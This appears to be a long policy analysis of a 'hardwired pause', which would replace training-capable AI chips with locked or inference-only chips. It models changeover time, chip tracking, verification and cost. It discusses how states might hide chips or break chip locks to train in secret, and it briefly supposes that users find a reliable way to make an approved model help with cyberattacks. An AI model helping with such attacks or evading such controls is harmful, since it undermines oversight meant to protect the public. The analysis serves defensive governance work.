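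If f is less than u, service gets worse as well. At f = 0.5 and u = 0.6, the new chips would handle 70 percent of demand after two years and could never handle more than 83 percent. The work left for the old chips would keep growing, and after about 21 months it would exceed their total capacity, even counting the chips that companies once used for training.

The changeover always finishes eventually if production grows faster than demand. If demand grows faster, the changeover either finishes early or never does, because the gap between demand and the new chips' capacity eventually starts to widen.

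The central case is close to the point where the changeover would never finish. If demand stayed flat during the lead time and then began to double every nine months, it would grow by about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the first month. Operators would install 1.8 million that month, leaving only 0.3 million to replace old chips. The changeover would take about 24 months after the lead time, instead of 8, and it would never finish if the starting installation rate were 20 percent lower.

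### How fast demand is growing now

Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026, roughly 300 times as many as two years earlier, according to *How to win the largest market in AI*, an essay by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. That is a doubling about every three months. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

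But token counts are a poor measure of how much computing work would have to move to inference-only chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power sold worldwide rose only about sixfold in those two years. If the computing power that serves Google's users grew at the same pace, each H100-equivalent processed nearly 50 times as many tokens by the end. Smaller models, better software and newer chips can all contribute to this gain. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

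Deloitte forecasts, in figures quoted by Normal Computing, that inference will rise from half of AI computing in 2025 to two thirds in 2026. If that is right and total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, grows 2.5-fold over the same period, the computing used for inference will grow roughly 3.3-fold. It would then double about every seven months, slightly faster than production. In the central case, a changeover that had to meet demand growing at this rate would never finish.

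Deloitte's forecast for inference may be too high, because AI companies also want chips for research. In the August podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the host Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed a shift from inference back to training as companies get closer to AI that improves itself. If that shift has already begun, inference has been growing more slowly than Deloitte expected, and the chips moved to training would be free for other work once a pause began.

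### Would demand keep growing under a pause?

Demand would probably grow more slowly during a pause, because much of its recent growth depended on better models. For example, a16z attributes part of the increase to the coding products Codex and Claude Code, which became popular as models got good enough to complete long programming tasks. A pause would prevent further improvements of that kind.

Use of the same models could still rise for years. Many companies have only begun to build AI into their work, and approved models that never changed would be easier to build on than models that developers replace every few months. A user who switches from asking questions to running agents can also need many times as much computing.

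A pause would also stop developers from training small models to match older, larger ones, which has been one of the main ways they have made AI cheaper. Operators could still improve the software that runs approved models, but the computing needed for each token would probably fall much more slowly than it does now. If people then used twice as many tokens, operators might need nearly twice as many chips.

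Cheaper hardware would lower prices and could raise demand. If hardwired chips turned out to be as cheap to run as Taalas suggests, uses that are too expensive today would become worthwhile. This would matter mostly towards the end of the changeover. While chips are scarce, operators can charge what customers are willing to pay, so a lower cost per token would increase their profits before it reduced their prices.

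Chips that had been used for research could meet some of the growth in demand during the lead time. In the central case, half of the running stock does no work for users, so operators could double the service without new chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder version of this shift, in which AI companies slow down by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustrative example of a single company, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The worldwide share probably starts above 19 percent.

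Using the research chips this way would keep customers satisfied at first but lengthen the changeover. If demand doubled during the 18 months of lead time and then stopped growing, the new chips would have to take over 40 million H100-equivalents of work instead of 20 million, and the changeover would take 31 months instead of 26. If demand kept doubling every 18 months, the changeover would take 38 months. Operators would also have no empty racks for the first replacement chips, so they would have to find space elsewhere or interrupt some services while swapping hardware.

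A fall in demand would shorten the changeover much less than a rise would lengthen it. If people lost interest in unchanging models and use fell by a fifth from today's level, the changeover would be only about a month shorter.

### Rationing and prices

Governments could always ensure that the changeover finishes by limiting AI use. When the formula gives "never", it means only that the new chips cannot meet all the demand at unchanged prices. If governments held total use at today's level, the changeover would still take 26 months in the central case, however much demand grew.

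AI use is already rationed to some extent. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so people use less AI than they would if chips were plentiful. The 20 million H100-equivalents in the central estimate cover only the service people receive now.

The less willing customers are to give up AI, the more prices would have to rise. Suppose demand at today's prices doubled while governments held use constant. The price would have to double if every 1 percent increase reduced use by 1 percent, and quadruple if it reduced use by only half a percent. Businesses that had reorganized their work around AI would probably be slow to give it up, which makes a large increase more likely.

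High prices would direct chips to the customers who could earn the most from them. Today those would probably be Anthropic and OpenAI, which Dylan Patel's interview describes as able to outbid everyone else because they make more money from each chip. Under a pause, smaller AI companies and their customers might lose service first. Governments could protect schools or hospitals with quotas, but they would then have to decide which uses deserved scarce computing and stop people from reselling their share.

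Rationing would also put political pressure on the pause. Krueger presents the plan as a way to stop AI development without wrecking the economy, and voters would judge that promise partly by what they paid for AI. A government could relieve the pressure by keeping old chips in service longer, but this would lengthen the changeover.

### If GPU production continued during the lead time

Letting factories make GPUs until the new chips were ready would avoid idle production lines and ease shortages, but it would also add to the work that inference-only chips later had to take over. At today's rate, 18 more months of production would add about 68 million H100-equivalents to the 40 million running now. If half of the added capacity served users, the work to be moved would rise from 20 million to 54 million H100-equivalents, and the changeover would take about 33 months instead of 26.

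Continued growth in GPU production would add only about a month to the replacement time. If output doubled every nine months, factories would make almost 150 million H100-equivalents during the lead time, and the work to be moved would reach about 94 million. But the production lines would also be four times as large by then. If the same share of them switched to inference-only chips, replacement would take about 9 months after the lead time, compared with 8 if GPU production had stopped at once. The much greater drawback would be the increase in training-capable chips, with the total ever sold rising from 50 million to nearly 200 million H100-equivalents.

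Governments could halt production of new AI chips or let it continue. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, considers a halt feasible because only a handful of companies and factories can make the chips, package them or supply their memory. *The Closing Window* examines a plan that lets production continue but tracks it closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centers.

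With training stopped, the existing research chips could cover a doubling of use, so new GPUs would be necessary only if demand more than doubled before the first replacements arrived. Governments might still allow some GPU production to keep factories and skilled workers in place.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the table below changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The central values are a lead time of 18 months, initial output of 800,000 chips a month that doubles every nine months, a k of 2.3, a running stock of 40 million H100-equivalents with half serving users, flat demand, and an immediate end to GPU production. Together they give an estimate of 26 months.

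| Input | Favorable value | Unfavorable value | Length of the changeover (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand from the day of the decision | None | Doubling every 9 months | 26 to never |
| Lead time (L) | 12 months | 36 months | 20 to 44 |
| Chips installed each month at the start | 1.5 million | 200,000 | 23 to 37 |
| GPU production during the lead time | Stops at once | Continues at today's rate | 26 to 33 |
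| Replacement ratio (k) | 3 | 1.5 | 24 to 29 |
| Running stock (S) | 30 million | 60 million | 24 to 29 |
| Inference share (u) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 24 to 28 |
| Growth in output | Doubling every 7 months | None | 25 to 29 |

The seven-month doubling in the last row is Epoch AI's older estimate for total computing capacity.

Better counts of existing chips would improve the estimate only slightly. If the workload to be moved were twice the central figure, the changeover would take only about five months longer, because the lead time would stay the same and factories would make the extra chips last, when their output is highest. A six-month delay in designing the lock would postpone completion by more than that.

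The ranking depends on the central values, and growth in output would rank higher if production started slowly. If production starts at 800,000 chips a month, holding output constant adds only three months to the changeover. At a starting rate of 200,000, it lengthens the changeover from 37 months to 61.

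## How much training capacity would remain during the changeover?

The central estimate is that the changeover would take 26 months, but the risk of secret or renewed training depends on how many training-capable chips are still working until then. On the first day, companies could switch off the half of the running stock used for research and training, about 20 million H100-equivalents. The other half would stay in service for a year and a half before replacements arrived in volume.

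### How quickly the old chips leave service

After the lead time, withdrawals of the chips that serve users would start slowly and speed up as factories raised their output. In a simple case, the new chips have to replace the whole stock (u = 1), and their production starts at today's rate (f = 1) and doubles every nine months. Their share of the work after t months is then 2^(t/9) − 1. They have taken over a quarter of the work after 2.9 months, half after 5.3 and all after 9, so the second half takes only 3.7 months.

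The next table applies the same growth to the central case, where the new chips have half the stock to replace but start later and more slowly.

| Months after the decision | Training-capable chips still running (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Just before | 40 |
| 0 to 18 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 22 | 11 |
| 24 | 6 |
| 26 | 0 |

Twenty million H100-equivalents is enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s each. One way to measure the total risk is to multiply the number of chips in service by the months they stay there. In the central case, the total is about 450 million H100-equivalent-months, 80 percent of it during the lead time. Cutting the lead time by six months would remove 120 million. Doubling the initial installation rate would remove only about 40 million, because it shortens a period when the number of old chips is already falling.

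Operators could also reduce the risk faster than the table suggests by first retiring the biggest, best-connected clusters, which are the most useful for training. But these clusters often contain the newest chips, which do the most work per unit of power.

All of this assumes that the research chips stop running on the first day. If governments let operators use them to meet growing demand, as many as 40 million H100-equivalents could be running throughout the lead time.

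### What should count as finished

The formula gives the month in which inference-only chips can do all the work. The old chips would still exist then, up to 50 million H100-equivalents if operators have kept the ones that were awaiting installation. Many might still be in their racks, and a government that left the agreement could turn them back on.

The changeover should therefore count as finished only when operators have destroyed the old chips or put them in sealed storage under inspection. Destruction is safer because stored chips could later be used to break the agreement, but some governments may insist on storage to keep the option of ending the pause.

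A percentage is a poor test of completion. If 99 percent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents were withdrawn, 500,000 would remain. For comparison, Colossus 1 has about 220,000 GPUs. A better test would be an absolute limit on remaining capacity, set below what a dangerous training run needs, though nobody knows exactly what that limit should be. *The Closing Window* points out that governments may recognize such thresholds only after passing them, and recommends acting early for that reason.

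Exemptions could easily leave more training capacity than any sensible limit would allow. Suppose governments let companies keep 5 percent (an invented figure) of the chips now running to retrain recommendation systems. That would leave 2 million H100-equivalents in service, all doing training of some kind. In the formula, the last few percent of the work moves to inference-only chips within days, but negotiations over exemptions could take much longer.

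### Could governments find 99.9 percent of the chips?

Krueger bases the figure of more than 99.9 percent on the research team's analysis. Outside researchers using public information have reached much lower figures. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house 15 percent. Of the chips it could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

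This comparison somewhat understates what a government could find. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and could not compel anyone to answer questions. A government can demand sales records, send inspectors and require owners to register their chips. Owners would probably declare most chips themselves.

Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may not have accurate paperwork. Missing only 0.1 percent of today's 50 million H100-equivalents would mean missing no more than 50,000. Even if governments found every other chip in the world, they would still have to find at least 92 percent of the estimated 660,000 smuggled into China. China's government could probably do that if it wanted to, so the 0.1 percent figure depends heavily on its cooperation.

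According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may be unreliable below that. A single hidden site with 50,000 H100s would be well above this threshold. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

Governing a chip can also be harder than locating it. *The Closing Window* notes that states may have many AI chips in secret military data centers and may refuse to let inspectors in. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. But states have overcome such reluctance before. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

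If governments controlled new production from the first day, no more chips could go missing, and inspectors could keep searching for the old ones for as long as the pause lasted. A figure of 99.9 percent is believable as the eventual result of that search if the major powers cooperate, but much less believable for the first months or for a pause that China opposes.

### What the missing chips could train

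If governments found exactly 99.9 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 20,000 would remain hidden. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. At 40 percent utilization, the hidden chips could perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26

operations in a year, where the last factor on the left is the number of seconds in a year. But 20 million was the total sold by the end of 2025. With the current estimate of 50 million, there would be 50,000 hidden H100-equivalents, capable of about 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year. Training at 8-bit precision could nearly double either figure.

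*The Closing Window* says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. If these are H100s and the run lasts 100 days (an assumed length), the run takes between 3.5 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The 50,000 hidden chips could match the larger run in 200 days. If the 100,000 GPUs were Blackwells instead, matching that run would take about 500 days.

Even if the 99.9 percent claim is right, it does not rule out one large secret training run. The owner would first have to bring the chips together or train across slow links, and either would add delay and a risk of discovery. A secret program would also have little computing power left for the experiments that developers do before a big run. But if governments found only 99 percent of the chips, the hidden ones could match the larger H100 run in 20 days.

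Better training methods would reduce the margin further. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, 50,000 chips could do as much after 26 months as 540,000 can today. A pause should slow this progress by closing most of the laboratories that produce it. Restrictions on research could slow it more, but governments would find them difficult to enforce.

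### Guarding the old chips in the meantime

During the lead time, the 20 million H100-equivalents still serving users could provide far more training capacity than any plausible hidden stock. Diverting 1 percent of them would provide 200,000, four times the 50,000 that governments might fail to find.

Switching off the existing chips would eliminate their training capacity, but also the AI services that run on them. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require switching them off, because the technical tools for checking what chips do are not ready to deploy. Data centers could turn back on once the tools were ready, so on this view users would lose their AI services until then.

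More selective controls inside the chips could avoid this. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a full kill switch too drastic because it would also stop unrelated work on the same system. But it finds that the more selective controls are mostly policy proposals that engineers cannot yet build. They would also be more useful in new chips than in the millions already installed.

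Governments could instead concentrate the chips in monitored sites. *How to Catch a GPU* describes sites with physical access for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments outside the chips that measure power use and network traffic. If inspectors lost confidence in a site, the operator could cut the power to all its chips from one point. Most of the computing power already belongs to a few large companies, so comparatively few chips would have to move. The main drawbacks are the loss of secrecy for companies and their customers, the disruption for small owners, and the need for a large permanent staff of inspectors. These drawbacks grow as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, because more sites then need watching.

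Monitoring works better if the chips can do little except run permitted models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Training changes a model's weights gradually, so a wipe would destroy the updated weights before anyone could copy all of them elsewhere. Another proposal would stop developers from secretly collecting a model's attempts at problems for reinforcement learning. Inspectors would record the data leaving the chips, recompute outputs on a trusted machine and look for differences that could conceal other information. Recomputing one answer in a hundred would use only about 1 percent of the chips' capacity.

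The proposal estimates that such measures might take around a year to put in place and that each would probably make training infeasible with current methods. Developing ways around them would take at least another year, unless AI sharply accelerated the research. If work began on the day of the decision, protection would last from about month 12 to at least month 24. For the first year, governments would have to rely on inspectors or shut the chips down. In the central case, 6 million H100-equivalents would still be running at month 24. Starting to build the tools before any decision to pause would reduce the early gap more than anything governments could do afterwards.

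Checking companies' records is cheaper, but not precise enough to verify a complete halt. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to log all their computing by purpose, and argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be good enough to verify a slowdown, but 6 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.2 million, enough for twelve clusters of 100,000.

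### The dispute over inference-only verification

Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips run only permitted models. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which develops such tools, calls for claims about what chips are running to be provable, so that rivals need not trust each other's documents. The field is still working on basic components and pilot systems.

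Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the available technical and political effort into this approach. The alternative, training verification, checks that any training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on the total number of operations. Lui thinks it is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui still sees some use for inference-only verification and does not want everyone to switch to training verification.

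AI 2040's *Plan A* has the opposite priority. In this scenario, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. As Lui describes it, the plan would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. This order makes technical sense because inference is easier to verify. A finished model's weights do not change, so an inspector can repeat a sample of its work and compare the results. During training the weights change constantly, and the inspector also has to judge whether the data, the method and the amount of computing are acceptable. If inference-only verification is ready first, data centers can return to service sooner.

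But proof that a chip runs only a permitted model does not show that the model is safe to run. A model able to do AI research would still be dangerous, and *The Closing Window* points out that a model which took 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. Starting with inference would also leave governments unable to supervise the training they chose to exempt, including the retraining of recommendation systems.

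Lui's caution matters less for a hardwired pause than for a slowdown, because a hardwired pause would permit very little training and would need inference-only verification just until the old chips were gone. But if demand for AI doubled every nine months and governments did not limit use, the old chips would never leave service, and verification meant to last about two years would become permanent. Some early work on training verification would therefore be worthwhile even under a hardwired pause, and recommendation systems would be a sensible place to start.

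## Could the changeover finish within a few years?

The changeover could probably finish within three years if a locked version of an existing chip worked without a major redesign and governments held AI use near today's level. If the decision came on January 1, 2027, the changeover would finish around the end of February 2029 under the central estimate of 26 months. A slow start could delay it until 2032, and even the fast scenario takes longer than a year.

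### Three scenarios

The starting date is a choice of convenience, since no government has scheduled such a decision. The new Congress convenes around that date, and Krueger thinks the debate may by then have moved from whether to pause AI to how to do it.

All three scenarios assume that GPU production stops on the day of the decision, that 40 million H100-equivalents are running, and that the replacement is a programmable chip with a lock.

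| | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (L) | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Inference share (u) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Replacement ratio (k) | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Chips installed each month at the start | 1.5 million | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth in output | None | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 9 months |
| Demand for AI | Flat | Flat | Rises by half during the lead time, then flat |
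| Work to move (H100-equivalents) | 13 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| Length of the changeover | 15 months | 26 months | 67 months |
| Finished | End of March 2028 | End of February 2029 | August 2032 |
| Within one year? | No | No | No |
| Within three years? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Within five years? | Yes | Yes | No |

The fast scenario has no growth because the factories start at today's full output and finish three months later. The dates mark when the new chips can do all the work. Destroying the old chips or sealing them in storage would take longer.

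In the central scenario, the changeover could still finish within three years if the lead time stretched from 18 to 28 months, or if operators started with only about 220,000 chips a month instead of 800,000. If both happened, it would take more than three years. It would also run two months past three years if demand doubled every 18 months.

The fast and slow scenarios are both unlikely, because each needs several inputs to be wrong in the same direction. The changeover could take even longer than in the slow scenario if demand kept doubling every 18 months. The formula would then give about ten years, assuming factories raised their output 750-fold. In practice, governments would have to limit AI use for the changeover to finish at all.

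OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which gives some support to the central estimate of the inference share. The worldwide share could be higher, since most companies that use AI chips do less research than OpenAI.

Hardwired chips might shorten the central scenario. If they arrived after 12 months and factories could make them from 50,000 wafers a month, they could take over all 20 million H100-equivalents of work by month 17 at a k of 3. At a k of 1, they would not finish until month 27, slightly later than the locked chips.

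Postponing the decision by a year, to January 2028, would hardly change how long the changeover takes. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, both the stock of chips and the factories' capacity would be about 2.5 times as large by then. The changeover would finish a year later, but governments would have to retire about 125 million H100-equivalents of training-capable chips instead of 50 million.

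### What the independent timetables cover

Researchers who study AI agreements have published several timetables for secure chips. These timetables measure different things, but most are longer than the central scenario.

| Source and measure | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, inference-only chips | 1–4 years | Partly included | 1–4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart, new chips with stronger security | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 years |
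| If Anyone Builds It, new chips that inspectors can monitor remotely | 2–5 years | 4 years | 6–9 years |
| If Anyone Builds It, security added to existing chips | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips that meter their own use | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

Scher and Thiergart rate inference-only chips as "medium" in feasibility, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. They estimate that designing and implementing the measure would take one to four years, most of it spent on research. They have low confidence in this estimate, which assumes political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Elsewhere in the report, they say that developing and testing such chips would take at least two years, and mass production would come after that.

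That longer figure is the most serious challenge to the central scenario. If development took two years and the first volume production and installation took another six months, the lead time would be 30 months and the changeover would last 38 months. Chip design has become faster since that figure was published, and OpenAI says AI helped it halve the usual development time. But faster design does not prove that a lock will withstand a government determined to break it.

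The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also has a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, with notes that cover chips inspectors could trust without gathering them in declared data centers. The notes estimate four years for new chips and one to two years for retrofits. The first figure comes from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. The second is the treaty drafters' own, more optimistic estimate, and it assumes that governments are already tracking the chips. Both periods begin only after the security research has succeeded.

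*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also takes its figures from Aarne and colleagues but gives a shorter development time. The treaty notes apply the estimate to a capable state trying to cheat in secret, which may explain the difference.

Four years of deployment is much longer than the eight months in the central scenario, probably because the four-year figure describes ordinary sales. If sales keep doubling every nine months and nobody retires any chips, then after nine months, chips made since the starting date will account for half of all the computing power ever sold. Their share will reach 90 percent after 30 months and about 97 percent after four years. The old chips would still be working, though, and a hardwired pause has to remove them. But it would not have to wait for sales growth to make the new chips outnumber the old ones, because it would stop GPU production and shut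 down the research chips.

Retrofits could be a useful backup if the changeover ran late. If engineers managed to add security to existing GPUs in three years, governments could apply it to the chips still in service. Retrofitted GPUs would still be physically able to train, so this would be a weaker safeguard than replacing them.

### How quickly Blackwell overtook Hopper

Nvidia's last change of generation shows how fast a new chip can spread. Blackwell chips overtook the older Hoppers in total computing power within about nine months. Blackwell production grew rapidly in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and by October the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped provided more computing power than its 4 million Hoppers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the B300, a later Blackwell model, brought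 in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent.

This supports the assumption that the industry can move its production lines to a new chip within a year, but it gives less support to the central scenario's starting rate. Three million Blackwells in nine months is about 330,000 a month, less than half the 800,000 assumed for the locked chip. Nvidia's suppliers are now much larger, and a stockpile of memory would help them start faster. But if production of the locked chip started at 330,000 a month, the changeover would take 32 months instead of 26.

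The comparison also leaves out most of the difficulty. The nine months exclude the lead time before Blackwell was ready for volume production. Customers wanted the new chip and kept their Hoppers running beside it. Blackwell overtook Hopper only because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, and there were still more Hopper chips. A locked chip would lack that advantage, because it would do slightly less work than the Blackwells that now make up much of the stock.

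### How quickly mining chips replaced GPUs

Special-purpose chips have driven GPUs out before, in Bitcoin mining. Miners earn coins by racing to solve a fixed type of calculation, and before 2013 most of them used GPUs. The first chips built only for that calculation reached customers in early 2013. Within about a year, the network's total speed had grown several hundredfold, and mining Bitcoin on a GPU generally no longer earned enough to cover the cost of the electricity.

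Hardwired AI chips, like mining chips, give up flexibility for efficiency. But one of the first mining machines did the work of roughly a hundred GPUs, while a hardwired AI chip might do the work of one or two. Mining chips were also much simpler, with no stored model or memory for conversations, so small companies could have them made on old production lines.

Bitcoin miners also had a financial reason to give up GPUs. Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of coins, which miners share according to how much computing they contribute, so every new mining chip reduced what GPU owners earned. They stopped mining with GPUs without any government ordering them to. With AI chips in short supply, inference-only chips would not make working GPUs unprofitable, so GPU owners would keep running them unless a government intervened.

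Many of the displaced GPUs went on to mine other cryptocurrencies or returned to gaming. A hardwired pause would have to prevent this kind of reuse.

### Is the technology ready?

No company is known to be running a frontier model on hardwired chips in volume. In October 2026, Nexithon Technologies still described only one model on a Taalas chip, Llama 3.1 8B. *Cerebrasが「3兆パラメータ級」を回すやり方を分解してみる* (technews, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has about 3 trillion weights. That is 375 times as many as Taalas's HC1 chip holds, and would fill 150 chips at the density Taalas expects from its next generation.

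Cerebras's plan for Kimi K3 shows that the delay from passing results between many chips is manageable. The plan spreads the model over 59 wafer-sized chips. Each chip processes one or two layers and passes its result to the next, as in Taalas's planned design, and each transfer takes only about two millionths of a second. But Cerebras's 59 chips are identical and use rewritable memory, while Taalas would have to manufacture 150 different ones.

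The central scenario avoids this difficulty by using programmable chips. Google has already split its eighth generation of TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, according to *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so it could hold long conversations, but it would need a lock to prevent training. The article also puts Nvidia's share of the inference chip market at 74 percent and cautions that newer designs have unproven manufacturing yields and still have to fit into existing data centers. Switching to one of these newer designs would probably take longer than switching to a locked GPU.

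The main technical risk in the central scenario is that the lock might fail. Scher and Thiergart warn that making inference chips bad enough at training could be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible", partly because researchers might invent training methods suited to those chips. A government could also run the missing operations on other processors or approximate them. If someone broke the lock after the changeover, the world would have replaced 20 million H100-equivalents of training capacity with the same amount of new training capacity. Keeping the new chips in inspected data centers for the first few years would limit the damage, but it would also give up some of the plan's main advantage.

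### What replacement would cost

Replacing the chips that serve users would cost roughly $380 billion at 2025 prices. This estimate is based on the $111 billion that Nvidia earned from computing products between February and October 2025. If all of that had come from the 3 million Blackwells, each would have cost $37,000. Some of it came from older chips, so the price per chip is probably a little high.

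The central scenario needs 8.7 million locked chips, which would cost about $320 billion at that price. Nvidia's total data-center revenue in the same months was $131.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, or 18 percent more than its revenue from computing products alone. Most of the difference came from networking equipment. Adding 18 percent to the cost of the chips brings the bill to $380 billion, about half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Buildings and power connections would add relatively little, because operators could reuse the ones they have.

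Hardwired chips could be far cheaper. With a k of 3, the same work would take about 250,000 wafers. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, the silicon would cost $2.5 billion, although masks, packaging, servers and the manufacturer's profit would multiply that figure.

### Would owners agree to write off their GPUs?

Owners would also lose the value of working chips. At the same price per unit of computing power, the 50 million H100-equivalents sold so far would have cost about $740 billion. Their average age is 13 months, so if companies spread the cost over five years, the chips would still be worth about $580 billion on their books on the day of the decision.

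Epoch AI found that the five largest American owners held 71 percent of computing power. If they still do, they would bear over $400 billion of the loss. They could afford long lawsuits and heavy lobbying, and they would have a strong reason to ask for exemptions. But negotiating compensation with five companies would be easier than negotiating with thousands.

Governments could buy the old chips at book value, bringing the total cost, including replacements, to about $960 billion. They could pay less by waiting, because by the end of the central scenario the average chip would be more than three years old and worth about a third of its original price. This saving would apply only to the chips still serving users, because the research chips would lose their purpose on the first day.

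The money companies stopped spending on GPUs could in principle cover all of this. At today's output and the same price, 18 months of GPU production would cost buyers about $1 trillion. But investors who had hoped for better models might withdraw, so governments would probably have to contribute.

### Could the economy avoid serious harm?

Krueger says the plan would work without "tanking the U.S. economy", which leaves room for some economic harm. The changeover supports part of this claim, because businesses could continue using AI and the research chips could cover a doubling of demand before the first replacements arrived.

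The greater danger is a fall in investment. The $1 trillion that buyers saved would be lost revenue for chipmakers and their suppliers, and most replacement orders would come only after the lead time. Data-center builders would also lose work, since the new chips would mostly go into existing buildings. Shares in AI companies could drop as soon as investors concluded that better models were not coming. Krueger describes AI development as a multi-trillion-dollar investment, so even a partial loss would be large.

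Governments could limit the fall by ordering the replacement chips on the first day and paying factories to stay ready. A severe recession then seems avoidable, but the companies and regions that depend most on AI construction would still be hit hard. The economy would also lose whatever growth better models would have brought, and that loss would increase the longer the pause lasted.

### Could one country hold everything up?

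A country that owned few chips could delay the end of the changeover without slowing the rest of it much. China accounts for about 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents of work to be moved. If it refused to take part for two years, other countries could still meet the schedule for replacing 90 percent of the chips that serve users. But China would keep perhaps 5 million H100-equivalents of training-capable chips, and the United States would be unlikely to destroy its own while China still had them.

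The United States has even more power to block the plan, because it has most of the chips and Nvidia designs most new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, but many people dismissed the bill in September as a messaging exercise. Krueger acknowledges this but argues that a growing cybersecurity crisis and the midterm results have changed the politics since then.

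The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan is where TSMC makes most advanced chips. Both could help stop GPU production, but because the replacements would depend on the same few suppliers, either could also delay them.

Governments could reduce this problem by retiring chips in matched stages. Each side might seal a tenth of its old chips, let inspectors confirm it, and move to the next tenth. No country would have to retire its chips long before the others, although a dispute at any stage could stop the process. The draft treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest a similar approach to declaring data centers. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The notes warn that stages also give states more time to hide chips.

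Countries that could not agree on replacing training hardware might still agree on monitoring it. *The Closing Window* proposes a plan that bans only training runs above a set size and relies on monitored data centers. The plan needs no new chips, so it could start before the changeover and continue if the changeover stalled.

### How would anyone fix a flawed model?

Hardwired chips make a dangerous flaw much harder to fix. Suppose users discovered a reliable way to make an approved model help with cyberattacks. Its developer could normally adjust the weights and load the new version the same day. But if the model were hardwired into a Taalas chip, any change larger than an adapter would require a new chip, as Nexithon Technologies points out.

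According to Taalas, the first corrected chips would take about two months. If each hardwired chip did the work of three H100s (k = 3), it would take about 6.7 million chips to do all 20 million H100-equivalents of work. Replacing them all at 1.3 million chips a month would take about five more months, so the whole repair would take about seven months.

Operators could get some protection in the meantime by running filters on ordinary processors to block dangerous requests and answers, and by changing the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. If the chips accepted only adapters digitally signed by an authority, that authority could also approve a small adapter. Filters and instructions would not remove the flaw, and attackers would have months to look for ways around them.

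Programmable chips would be much easier to repair, because operators could load corrected weights within minutes. But somebody would have to train those weights, so a pause that allowed such repairs would need a small, closely inspected training center, and governments would have to agree on what counted as a repair. Without an agreed limit, developers could keep improving the model through a series of repairs.
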